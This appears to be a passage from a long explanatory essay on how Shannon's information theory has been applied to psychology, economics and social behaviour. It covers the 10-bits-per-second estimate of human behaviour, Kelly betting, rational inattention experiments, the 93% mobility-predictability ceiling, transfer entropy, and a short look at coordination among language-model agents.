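The loudness table shows what he meant. Suppose we shuffle the response labels, so that people who had called a 70-decibel tone "70" or "72" now call it "84" or "68". The mutual information is still 1.65 bits, though the listeners would seem to have lost all sense of loudness. In the actual data, nearly all their mistakes fell on neighbouring levels, which is probably the best clue to how hearing works, but this does not affect the figure.

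Researchers can put structure back by specifying how bad each error is or how similar the meanings are. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues did this for colour names in 2018. They represented each colour a speaker might mean as a spread of probability over similar colours, so that confusing two shades of red counted as a smaller error than confusing red with green. Luce's objection therefore applies more to the plain entropy formula than to Shannon's theory as a whole. *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*, a 2024 UC Irvine School of Social Sciences talk on "grounded meaning representations", revisited his argument.

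Laming also thought the theory could still be useful. He thought that treating people as senders of messages had left psychology with words such as "capacity" that had been "stripped of their meaning". But he saw great potential in treating a person as a physical system and asking where information about the stimulus gets lost. This approach relies on the data processing inequality and doesn't require assuming that the brain uses an efficient code.

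### Did Miller distort Shannon?

In *Facing Facts about 'Information' in Psychology*, Susswein (2013) accuses Miller of "gross distortions" of Shannon's concepts. He argues that Miller mixed Shannon's mathematics with the speculations of Wiener and Weaver, and that the information-processing psychology Miller helped to found has no substantive connection with information theory. In his view, signals travel but messages do not, so it makes no sense to speak of a mind receiving "information" in Shannon's sense.

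Some of Miller's statements are wrong if we read them strictly. He wrote that the amount of information is the same concept as variance, the usual measure of how widely numbers are spread. A coin toss that pays nothing or $1 has the same entropy as one that pays nothing or $100, but the second payoff has 10,000 times the variance.

Still, it would be wrong to judge the whole paper by such sentences.

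Miller mostly used mutual information to summarise tables of right and wrong answers, which requires no code and no theorem about capacity. When bits failed to predict memory span, he said so and proposed a different unit. He also thought the recurrence of the number seven in both kinds of experiment was probably a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Susswein finds the vocabulary of information-processing psychologists confused, but grants that they made important contributions to knowledge.

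### Ten bits per second

The approach returned to the news when two Caltech neuroscientists, Zheng and Meister (2024), applied it to almost everything people do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimate that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion bits per second.

Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, an estimate that Shannon published in 1951, so the rate is

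2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typing can reasonably be modelled as a channel in which the manuscript is the input, the keystrokes are the output, and typing errors are the noise. The typist uses the channel ten times a second. Zheng and Meister answer the objection that the predictability of English artificially lowers the estimated information rate by pointing out that typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

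Blindfold cube-solving gives a similar number. A competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, or 2⁶⁵, so the inspection must supply about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, inspection took about 5.5 seconds:

65 bits / 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

Because inspecting the cube takes about as long as turning it, Zheng and Meister doubt that slow fingers are the main limit.

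Their other estimates range from about 5 bits per second for Hick's lamps to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so ten is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some also depend on an assumed list of possible answers. The estimate for objects assumes 1,000 possible nouns, so naming two objects in half a second comes to 40 bits per second. With a list of 30,000 nouns, the same performance would come to about 60.

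Two memory records suggest that Miller's point about items still holds. One champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second, and another memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The second rate is more than three times the first in bits, but the champions memorised similar numbers of items per second, 4.9 digits and 4.1 cards. This comparison is only suggestive, because the contests last for different times and champions recode what they see.

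The comparison with the senses is weaker. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, could transmit about 270 bits per second, and multiply by 6 million cones to get 1.6 billion. That figure is a capacity, calculated as if the cells were independent, whereas the typist's 10 bits per second is a rate achieved on ordinary text. Real scenes are repetitive and rarely drive the cells to capacity, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. The gap is surely enormous, but the specific factor of 100 million has little meaning.

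### What the figure leaves out

Zheng and Meister explain that behaviour has no entropy until someone decides which differences count. For example, measuring a toe-scratch in microns gives more bits than measuring it in centimetres. They use a specific task to decide which differences count. Striking a different key counts as a different action, but striking the same key in 91 rather than 92 milliseconds does not.

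Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. If those are included, he told The New York Times (2024), "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second" was his 2025 reply with Andrew Pruszynski. But Sauerbrei had also told the newspaper that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, so the two sides disagree more about what the measurements cover than about the measurements themselves.

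Paradromics, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, has put a number on posture. It counts 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

The figure of 465 is too high for the choices it describes, because joints move together and a knee's position now largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later. Yet allowing 100 positions per joint would double the figure. Both 10 and 465 depend on the particular list of actions being counted, so neither is the information rate of a human being.

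Jiang (2026) suggests a way to reconcile them in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. On this view, the 10 bits per second measure how fast people update high-level choices, such as which face of the cube to turn next. The grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch help carry out that choice and are not counted. Caltech's announcement, *Thinking Slowly*, went further and said that humans "think" at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister measured what people do in tasks with a definite right answer, and Jiang regards the speed of any inner stream of plans or meanings as an open empirical question.

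### From typing speed to AI

Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, exists to let people become "symbiotic with AI", because fingers are too slow and humans have a "bandwidth problem". Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

Their prediction follows from the data processing inequality if the limit is how fast the brain forms choices, before any signal reaches the muscles. In that case, an implant that reads those choices cannot convey more of them than the brain makes. The cube-solving times support this premise but don't prove it because, as Jiang notes, every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies. He expects real gains from better interfaces, especially for people whose bodies no longer carry out their intentions,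 but doubts that adding electrodes will speed up meaningful communication by orders of magnitude. The devices that Zheng and Meister review were still below the proposed limit. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister also use the figure to compare people with machines. They expect machines to excel at every human task because computing power keeps doubling. They imagine roads rebuilt for vehicles that think at kilobits per second, with humans advised to keep off them as snails should keep off highways. Speed does matter in traffic and in StarCraft, where organisers of matches between people and programs have limited how fast the programs may act. But a rate in bits does not measure how good the choices are. A grandmaster and a beginner who each choose among 32 legal chess moves convey at most 5 bits per move, so the beginner,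 who may well move faster, could have the higher rate.

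## Economics: betting and limited attention

A rate in bits doesn't usually measure how good someone's choices are, but gambling is an exception. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs proved a theorem that gives the rate at which a gambler who reinvests winnings can turn bits into money. Decades later, the economist Christopher Sims used mutual information to measure how much attention people need to notice things. Kelly's theorem is correct under its conditions, but problems began when people treated it as advice. Sims's proposal depends on how human attention works, so experimenters could test it.

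### Kelly's gambler

Shannon's coding theorem gives mutual information a meaning only where someone can design a code. Engineers were designing radar detectors to maximise it, although nobody encodes the echo from an aircraft. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) called this unjustified without further analysis and looked for a situation where mutual information mattered even without a code.

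Kelly's gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are evenly matched, so bets are at even money. The wire is noisy, and its tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their capital on every tip, W wins and L losses turn a starting sum V₀ into

V = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L

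Over many bets the share of wins settles at q, so the growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f)

This is largest when f = q − p. Substituting that stake gives

G = 1 + q log₂ q + p log₂ p = 1 − H(q)

which is the mutual information between the tip and the result.

At even odds, staking 20% of capital on a tip that is right 60% of the time maximizes long-run growth. The growth rate is then 0.6 log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.029 bits per bet, which equals 1 − H(0.6). Capital grows by about 2% per bet and doubles roughly every 34 bets. At a stake of 40%, it would slowly shrink. Staking everything gives the highest average outcome, which rises 20% with each bet, but after ten bets about one gambler in 165 has 1,024 times the starting sum and the rest have nothing.

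The result extends to races with many runners. If the odds match the true probabilities, the gambler should divide their capital among the runners in proportion to each one's probability given the tip, and the growth rate is H(X) − H(X|Y). If the odds are wrong but the track takes no cut, the tip still adds exactly its mutual information to the growth rate. Kelly found that the formulas lose this simple interpretation once the track takes a cut.

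The theorem also requires that the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the stake. Kelly imagined a man whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He should maximise his expected gain, and mutual information no longer measures what a tip is worth to him. A tip that is right 90% of the time carries about 18 times as much information as one that is right 60% of the time, but it earns him only four times as much, an average of 80 cents a week instead of 20.

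### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorem but rejected the advice that investors drew from it. His *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, reprinted from 1979) concedes that over enough bets the growth-maximiser will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But the probability of finishing ahead doesn't measure how far ahead or behind each person finishes, which people may reasonably care about.

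Suppose someone values wealth in proportion to its square root, so that four times the money is twice as good. With the 60% tip, this person does best by staking about 38% each time, however many bets remain. Growth at that stake is close to zero, and Kelly's gambler will almost certainly be richer eventually. The person still prefers the larger stake because it gives a better chance of an enormous fortune. A more cautious person might stake 10% and give up only a quarter of the maximum growth.

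Kelly anticipated part of this. He wrote that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich. He said he used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, not because of how the gambler values money.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends the strategy by citing its other properties, such as maximising median wealth and minimising the time needed to reach large, distant goals. These are good reasons for an investor with such goals to use it. Ziemba also admits that it can require extremely large bets when short-term prospects are favourable. For example, an even-money bet with a 95% chance of winning requires a stake of 90% of the bettor's wealth.

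Kelly's strategy can also take a very long time to outperform others. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a 1993 paper, found that this is true for risky investments such as many business ventures, though the strategy can dominate within a moderate number of plays when risk is low. Even with the 60% tip, Kelly's gambler has roughly an 18% chance of having less than the starting sum after 100 bets.

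A newer defence, ergodicity economics, uses growth to explain why people dislike risk at all. A process is ergodic when the average over many people at one moment equals the average for one person over a long time. The physicist Ole Peters argued in *Nature Physics* in 2019 that economists had relied on the first average when people experience the second. In one of his examples, a coin adds 50% to a person's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Average wealth across a large crowd rises 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who keeps tossing loses about 5% per toss in the long run. Peters concluded that people who refuse the coin may simply be maximising growth.

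Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang, who study decisions under risk, replied in 2020 that standard economic theory doesn't assume ergodicity. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, which Kelly's method reproduces, and staking a quarter of one's wealth on each toss makes the same coin profitable. The dispute is about what people want. In a small experiment that David Meder and colleagues published in 2021, volunteers were more cautious when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to it, as Peters's theory predicts. This is some evidence that people respond to how wealth grows, but it doesn't settle Samuelson's question of whether people with other tastes are making a mistake.

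### Attention at a price per bit

Sims wanted to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news that anyone can look up. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of finite capacity. In an economic model, this limit has much the same effect as a cost of adjusting prices or plans. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) argued that the capacity limit could replace several more elaborate assumptions and leave fewer free parameters.

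In the version that most economists now use, a person starts with probabilities for the state of the world x and picks a rule f(y|x), the chance of taking each action y in each state. The best rule maximises

E[U(y, x)] − λ I(x; y)

where U is the payoff and λ is the price of a unit of information. Sims originally set a fixed capacity. A price allows people to pay more attention when more is at stake.

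Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, work through the case of a manager who sets a price while costs fluctuate. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve with variance σ², the manager's price moves on average by a fraction

ξ = 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²)

of the ideal amount, or not at all if this number is negative. Here r measures how costly a wrong price is, and a measures how strongly the ideal price depends on costs. Suppose that ξ is three-quarters. If typical fluctuations became half as large, ξ would fall to zero and the manager would stop following them. A firm can therefore respond quickly to its own large shocks and ignore small changes in the wider economy.

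When people choose from a list of options, the model gives a formula that economists already knew. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that the chance of choosing option i when the payoffs are v is

P(i|v) = P(i) e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P(j) e^(v_j/λ)

where P(i) is how often the person picks i overall. Choosing i slightly more often in a given situation gains v_i but costs λ log[P(i|v)/P(i)], because departing from one's usual pattern takes information. Under the best rule, the difference between the two is the same for every option the person ever chooses, and rearranging that equality gives the formula.

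If all the options look alike in advance, this is the logit rule, which economists use to model choices such as shopping and voting. The attention model avoids a well-known flaw in that rule. Suppose travellers split evenly between a train and a red bus, and the operator adds an identical blue bus. The ordinary logit rule predicts that a third of the travellers will take each option. In the attention model, nobody spends effort telling the buses apart, so the train keeps its half.

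### Why one look at a screen is different

Matějka and McKay justify the cost by supposing that people learn through yes-or-no questions that all cost the same. By the coding theorem, the expected number of questions is then proportional to the mutual information. The result requires both this equal cost and the ability to ask any question.

Sims recognised that much investigation isn't like this. A drug company's chief executive might order a clinical trial, test two package designs on consumers, or step outside to see whether it is raining. Each yields one bit if its two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. Sims wrote that counting them as bits under a capacity limit is "no help to decision making".

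The number of bits can also fail to reflect how hard something is to see. Suppose a screen shows 100 balls, and it is equally likely that 49 or 51 of them are red. The answer to "Are most of the balls red?" carries one bit, just as it would if the two possibilities were 10 and 90. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the two cases would be equally hard for someone who could ask a knowledgeable person or read the number off the screen. Someone judging by eye would find the 49-or-51 case much harder. In Shannon's terms there is no encoder, because nobody has arranged the balls to suit the viewer's eyes.

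The coding theorem also relies on long blocks. Someone who judges such screens correctly 67% of the time gets about 0.085 bits from each. An engineer could supply answers of that quality using an average of 0.085 questions per screen, but only by encoding many screens together. A person who answers each screen before seeing the next cannot encode them together.

Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the model describes people as if they had allocated their attention optimally. They expect it to work best for decisions that people make often and with plenty of information available, such as when a personnel manager reads CVs every day. They defend entropy as a convenient benchmark, not a universal law.

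### Counting red balls

The most thorough tests use this kind of screen. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students at New York University and Columbia 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. The students had no time limit. A few counted the balls, and the rest traded accuracy against effort.

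Dean and Neligh tested whether people adjust their attention. A safe option paid 50 points towards the chance of a prize. A second option paid slightly more if 51 balls were red, and less if 49 were. When 51 were red, the 28 participants chose the second option only 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. This made it worthwhile to look carefully, and the second option's share when 51 were red rose to 56%. Its share could not have risen if attention were fixed, because a new option could then only take choices away from the old ones.

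Another experiment varied the reward for correctly judging whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. The 52 participants each made 50 choices at rewards of 5, 40, 70 and 95 points. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The choices of 81% of participants did not depart significantly from the general idea that people weigh the benefits of information against some cost.

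But if the cost of attention is proportional to mutual information, accuracy should rise much more steeply with reward. With two equally likely states, the logit rule implies that the log odds of a correct answer are proportional to the reward. Accuracy of 67% at 5 points therefore implies about one mistake in 700,000 at 95 points, whereas participants made one mistake in four. Averaging over people with different costs could exaggerate this discrepancy, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the rule predicts in 66 and significantly faster in 8. Caplin and Dean had already reported the same weak response to incentives in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*.

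A third test changed the starting probabilities, with mixed results. The model implies that people should stop looking once one answer is likely enough in advance, and always give that answer. Between 27% and 35% of the participants who should have stopped did so, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking.

### Similar states

In the last experiment, 23 participants had to say whether the number of red balls was above 50. The number ranged from 47 to 54 in the narrowest version and from 41 to 60 in the widest. Every correct answer paid $10, so the correct answer and the reward were the same for 51 red balls as for 60.

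The mutual information cost implies that people should be equally accurate in both cases. If someone is right 80% of the time whatever the number, the answers carry 1 − H(0.8), or about 0.28 bits. Now suppose that accuracy is 65% for the half of the numbers nearest 50 and 95% for the rest. Average accuracy and earnings are unchanged, but the answers carry about 0.39 bits because they also reveal something about how far the number is from 50. That extra information earns nothing, so a person should avoid acquiring it if each bit has a cost.

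Participants made more mistakes when the count was near 50, and their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. The formula did not predict this because it treats the states as interchangeable labels. Duncan Luce had objected to the same treatment in psychology.

*Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice* (Woodford, 2012) discusses an older case of the problem. In 1977, Shaw and Shaw told people how likely a letter was to appear at each of eight places on a screen, then briefly showed them an E, T or V at one of those places. People only had to name the letter, so if mutual information is the right measure of limited attention, they should have been equally accurate everywhere. But they made more errors when the letter appeared in an unlikely place. Woodford kept the idea that perception is as accurate as limited capacity allows, but measured that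 capacity differently.

### Replacing the cost

Economists have proposed two main repairs. Posterior-separable costs keep the form of Sims's cost but replace entropy with another function:

cost = κ (E[T(posterior)] − T(prior))

The posterior is the set of probabilities a person assigns after looking, κ scales the cost of information, and T can be any strictly convex function. Setting T = −H gives mutual information. Generalised entropy, a family of such functions with one extra parameter, allows accuracy to rise more slowly with reward. Raising mutual information to a power has a similar effect, but the result is no longer posterior-separable.

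Neighbourhood-based costs, which Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed, deal with similarity. They group the states into overlapping neighbourhoods and charge separately for information within each one:

cost = Σ κ_i μ(X_i) I_i

Here μ(X_i) is the probability that the state lies in neighbourhood X_i, and I_i is the mutual information between state and signal within that neighbourhood. Dean and Neligh used one neighbourhood containing every state and a small one for each adjacent pair, such as 50 and 51 red balls. Switching abruptly from one answer at 50 to the other at 51 then carries a large penalty, so the predicted behaviour changes gradually, with mistakes near the boundary.

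They fitted these costs to the experiments that varied reward and distance. The scores below penalise extra parameters, and lower is better.

| Cost function | Reward | Distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 379 | 485 | 1,689 |
| Neighbourhoods with ordinary entropy | 379 | 326 | 1,690 |
| Neighbourhoods with a power of mutual information | 55 | 334 | 670 |
| Neighbourhoods with generalised entropy | 56 | 334 | 647 |

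Neighbourhoods alone can't improve the fit to the reward experiment, because it had only two states. Fitting both experiments requires both repairs. Dean and Neligh reached the same conclusion in the 2023 version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They found that people adjust their attention sensibly, but that a more flexible cost fits better than one linear in Shannon's measure.

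The data don't show which flexible cost is right. Generalised entropy has the better combined score, but in the experiment on starting probabilities the power version best described 43% of participants and generalised entropy only 10%. The estimates also differ between tasks. Generalised entropy's parameter, which equals 1 for Shannon's formula, was 13.4 in the reward experiment and 1.05 in the distance experiment. The second estimate may mean little, since every correct answer in that experiment paid the same amount. Even so, economists can't yet apply a cost fitted to one task to another with much confidence.

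The new cost functions also lose the original justification, because mutual information raised to the third or fourth power no longer counts yes-or-no questions and the coding theorem doesn't apply to it. It is an ordinary economic cost function, which economists have to justify by showing that it fits behaviour. Hébert and Woodford offer a different foundation for theirs, in which people gather evidence step by step.

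The change matters little for many purposes. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that people learn more about whatever matters more to them under almost any reasonable formula for the cost of information. But some conclusions depend on the formula, including whether investors hold too few different assets and whether a market has one equilibrium or several.

Economists have therefore mostly treated rational inattention as a hypothesis to test and amend, as Shannon had asked of people who borrowed his theory. Sims stated a quantitative assumption about people, others worked out its implications, and experiments showed where it failed. Economists misuse it when they cite the coding theorem as proof that the effort of glancing at a screen is proportional to the bits a person takes in, or when they rely on the original formula for a conclusion that would change under cost functions that fit better.

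## Social behaviour: predicting movement and tracing influence

Economists could test rational inattention by showing people screens of red and blue balls. Researchers who study whole populations usually have only records of what people did, such as where they used their phones and what they posted. Some have used these records to argue that human movement is 93% predictable, and others have used them to measure how much one person influences another. Both groups use sound formulas but often draw stronger conclusions than the formulas support.

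### Where the 93% comes from

In 2010 Chaoming Song, Zehui Qu, Nicholas Blumm and Albert-László Barabási analysed three months of billing records for 50,000 mobile phone users. The records gave the tower nearest to each call, and a tower served about 3 square kilometres. Song and colleagues wrote each person's movements as a sequence of towers, one per hour. A typical user made no calls in about 70% of the hours, so the researchers had to estimate the entropy of the complete sequences. They dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps.

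The entropy they wanted was the uncertainty about a person's next tower for someone who knows all the earlier ones. They estimated it with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a file by finding strings that have occurred before:

S ≈ log₂ n / (average of Λ_i)

Here n is the number of hours, and Λ_i is the length of the shortest string starting at hour i that has not appeared earlier. People with a fixed routine repeat long strings, so their Λ_i values are large and their entropy is low. The most common entropy was about 0.8 bits. At that entropy, in a complete record of 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the shortest new string would average about 14 hours long.

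Fano's inequality then turns the entropy into a ceiling Π on the accuracy of any predictor. If the person visits N places, the ceiling solves

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For 0.8 bits and 50 places, the solution is Π ≈ 0.926, or roughly 93%, which makes the two terms on the right about 0.38 and 0.42. The number of places has little effect on the result. For example, 64 places would give 92.8%.

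The base of the logarithm matters more. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of the field by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), uses a natural logarithm in the estimator and base 2 in Fano's formula. Combining the two as printed would give a ceiling of 95.1% for the same person.

### What the ceiling means

Song and colleagues' summary gave 93% as the "potential" predictability of people's movements, but they did not build a predictor that was right 93% of the time. Guessing the place a person visited most often at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. The university's headline, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (Northeastern University, 2010), dropped the word "potential" and replaced movement with behaviour in general.

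The best possible predictor may also fall far short of the ceiling. Suppose that in 80% of hours a person is equally likely to be in either of two places, and in the remaining hours their location is certain. The average entropy is 0.8 bits, but no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2). A predictor can reach the 93% ceiling only if one place always has a probability of 93% and all the others are equally likely.

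The same problem arises in online shopping, where researchers use the formula to set an upper limit on how often a recommendation can match a user's next choice. Xu and colleagues describe a correction that lowers this limit by accounting for how much more popular some of the other items are than the rest.

### Staying in one place

Much of the 93% comes from people usually staying where they are from one hour to the next. Someone who moves twice a day is in the same place as an hour earlier about 92% of the time. If we check every minute instead, the figure rises to 99.9% with no change in the person's habits.

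Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, measured this effect using location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, most of them linked to a university. With hourly intervals and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, close to the scale of the phone study, the ceiling on prediction accuracy was 95.5%, but guessing that people would not move was right 88.3% of the time.

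They then removed the long stays and asked where each person would go next. The ceiling fell to 71.1%, and a simple predictor based on the current place was right 39.8% of the time. This test measures how predictable journeys are better than the hourly figure does, though the hourly figure might suit a phone company that needs to know how many customers will be near a tower.

The ceiling also depends on how places are defined and which ones are counted. Xu and colleagues report that in one study it rose from about 90% to 93% as the grid became coarser, because nearby places merged. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) reports that another team lowered the ceiling to between 81% and 85% by excluding places that people could not reach in time.

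Results from online services vary just as much. *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life* (2013) found almost the same pattern as the phone study among players moving around an online game's universe. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) found that ceilings clustered around 40% on Gowalla, a service where users checked in at places they visited. Some users visited many places, and 23 users never returned to any place. The 93% figure therefore describes one kind of record at one resolution, and there is no reason to expect it of human behaviour in general.

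### Predictors that beat the ceiling

Some predictors have done better than the ceilings calculated for their data, so 93% isn't safe even as a loose upper bound. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, tested seven kinds of predictor on three sets of location records. Each had to predict the next place that differed from the current one. A second-order Markov chain, which uses only the last two places, came close to the ceiling, and the best neural network went well past it.

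| Records | Calculated ceiling | Markov chain | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivaMov (Lyon) | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Nokia (Lake Geneva) | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| GeoLife (Beijing) | 43% | 40% | 70% |

Fano's inequality is a theorem, so these results cannot refute it. Apart from luck on a small test, a predictor can exceed the ceiling only if the entropy estimate was too high, the predictor had information that the estimate left out, or the ceiling and the predictor's accuracy describe different things.

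Kulkarni and colleagues blame the entropy estimate. They found that places far apart in a sequence still carried information about each other, and that the compression method missed many of these links. Missed links look like randomness, so they raise the entropy estimate and lower the predictability ceiling calculated from it. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) similarly reports that the estimate approaches the true entropy very slowly and is usually too high when records are short or people visit many places.

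Kulkarni and colleagues also overstate the ceiling's dependence on treating movement as a Markov process, in which only the last few places matter. Fano's inequality doesn't require this, and compression can estimate the entropy of many processes with longer memories if the record is long enough. The compression estimate does require a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical rules stay the same. Someone who changes jobs halfway through the record breaks this condition, because their old commute no longer helps predict their new one.

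The comparison has another problem, because it sets a ceiling for each whole dataset against predictor accuracy averaged over individuals. The PrivaMov ceiling comes from an entropy of 6.63 bits and 2,651 places. Nobody who visits fewer than 99 places can have an entropy that high, so the figure may partly reflect mixing 100 people's routines. The networks did beat the published ceilings, but we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the compression method.

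### Errors in both directions

The method can also set the ceiling much too high. In *BER-PEF*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested it on Foursquare check-ins from New York and Tokyo. They replaced a growing share of the next locations with random ones, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. If half the locations are random, even a perfect predictor can be right only slightly more than half the time. The compression-based ceiling missed the range of plausible values by about 10 percentage points on average. It was about 44 points above the accuracy of the best of three trained predictors.

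An alternative estimate, based on how often similar histories lead to the same next place, came within about 1 point of the best predictor's accuracy. This is useful, but it doesn't prove that predictors can improve by only 1 more point. An estimate close to the accuracy of today's predictors could be too low for better ones, as Kulkarni's Markov chains suggest.

Xu and colleagues also show why a ceiling on accuracy has to be stated for a particular set of inputs. When they gave a network the time and the type of place as well as the sequence of locations, its accuracy in Tokyo rose from about 35% to as much as 41%. A predictor given someone's calendar as well could do better still, and might exceed a ceiling calculated from past locations alone without contradicting any theorem.

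Errors in the entropy also affect comparisons between groups. *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns* (de Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti, 2026) examined a simpler entropy, based only on how often a person visits each place, using the records of 543,155 smartphone users in ten countries. The number of places and the number of visits explained 90.7% of its variation between people. A typical month contained 77 visits, but the paper's simulations suggested that an accurate estimate needs about 600.

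Women's movements had about 5% higher entropy than men's, but the gap fell to about 1% when de Sojo and colleagues compared men and women with similar numbers of visits and places. The compression-based entropy also depended strongly on both numbers. A researcher who finds that one group is "less predictable" than another therefore needs to check that the two records are equally long and detailed.

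### Transfer entropy

Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in 2000 to measure how much one process helps to predict another. For two people, Alice and Ben, it is

T(Alice → Ben) = H(Ben's next post | Ben's past) − H(Ben's next post | Ben's past, Alice's past)

Transfer entropy from Alice to Ben is the mutual information between Alice's past and Ben's next post, given Ben's past. If Alice posts a random 0 or 1 every hour and Ben copies it an hour later, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from Alice to Ben and zero from Ben to Alice. Ordinary mutual information between two people's posts can be positive merely because both have regular habits. Transfer entropy removes this effect if Ben's past already reveals his habits.

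Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan applied the measure to the timing of social media posts in *Information Transfer in Social Media* (2011). A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2012), converted the content of tweets into lists of numbers and tested whether one user's past tweets helped predict another user's next tweet. This method can detect a response that involves no retweet or mention, and the paper found predictive links even between users who neither followed nor mentioned each other.

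Such a link is a real finding about prediction. To call it influence, we also have to believe that Ben would have posted something different if Alice's posts had been different.

### The exclusive-or problem

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy can overstate flow and understate influence, so it should not be pictured as information moving from one person to another, even though it has a direction and a size. Both errors can occur with the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

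Suppose Alice posts a random 0 or 1 every hour, and Ben posts 1 whenever Alice's last post differed from his own last post, and 0 otherwise. Neither Alice's last post nor Ben's helps predict Ben's next post on its own, but together they determine it. The transfer entropy from Alice to Ben is therefore 1 bit. James and colleagues object to describing this bit as something that flowed from Alice, because it comes only from the two posts combined.

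Alice does seem to influence Ben here, since changing her post would change his. This example is therefore a stronger objection to the word "flow" than to the word "influence".

In the second example, Alice and Ben each post 0 or 1 at random, and Cara posts 1 if their last posts differed and 0 if they matched. Alice's and Ben's posts together determine Cara's, but the transfer entropy to Cara from either one alone is zero. A researcher who checked every pair of users would wrongly conclude that nobody influences Cara.

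James and Crutchfield later helped develop an "intrinsic" version, which *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) describes as leaving out these combined effects. This version would help with the first example, where the combined effect inflates the apparent flow. It can't recover the missing influence in the second, where the researcher has to consider Alice and Ben together. Among 1,000 users, each person has nearly 500,000 possible pairs of influencers, plus larger groups.

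### Common causes

A more ordinary problem on real social media is that two people may respond to the same thing. Suppose Alice and Ben follow the same football team but have never heard of each other. Alice posts each result immediately, and Ben posts it an hour later. If wins and losses are equally likely and unpredictable, the transfer entropy from Alice to Ben is 1 bit per match, the same as if Ben were copying her, even though he would post the same results if she closed her account.

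Including the match results in the calculation would reduce the transfer entropy to zero. But researchers can only include causes they have recorded, and people also share news sources, working hours and recommendation algorithms. Such causes could explain the links that the 2012 study found between unconnected users. Longer records would only make the same misleading number more precise, whereas an experiment that randomly hid some of Alice's posts from Ben would separate her influence from these shared causes.

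### Coordination among AI agents

Such experiments are much easier with AI agents, because the researcher controls what each agent sees. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten language model agents playing a guessing game. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. They were told only whether the group's guess was too high or too low.

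This feedback is a common cause by design. It also makes coordination difficult. If ten agents learn that the sum of their guesses is too high and each lowers its guess by 5, the sum falls by 50, which may be far too much. The group does better if its members respond differently from one another.

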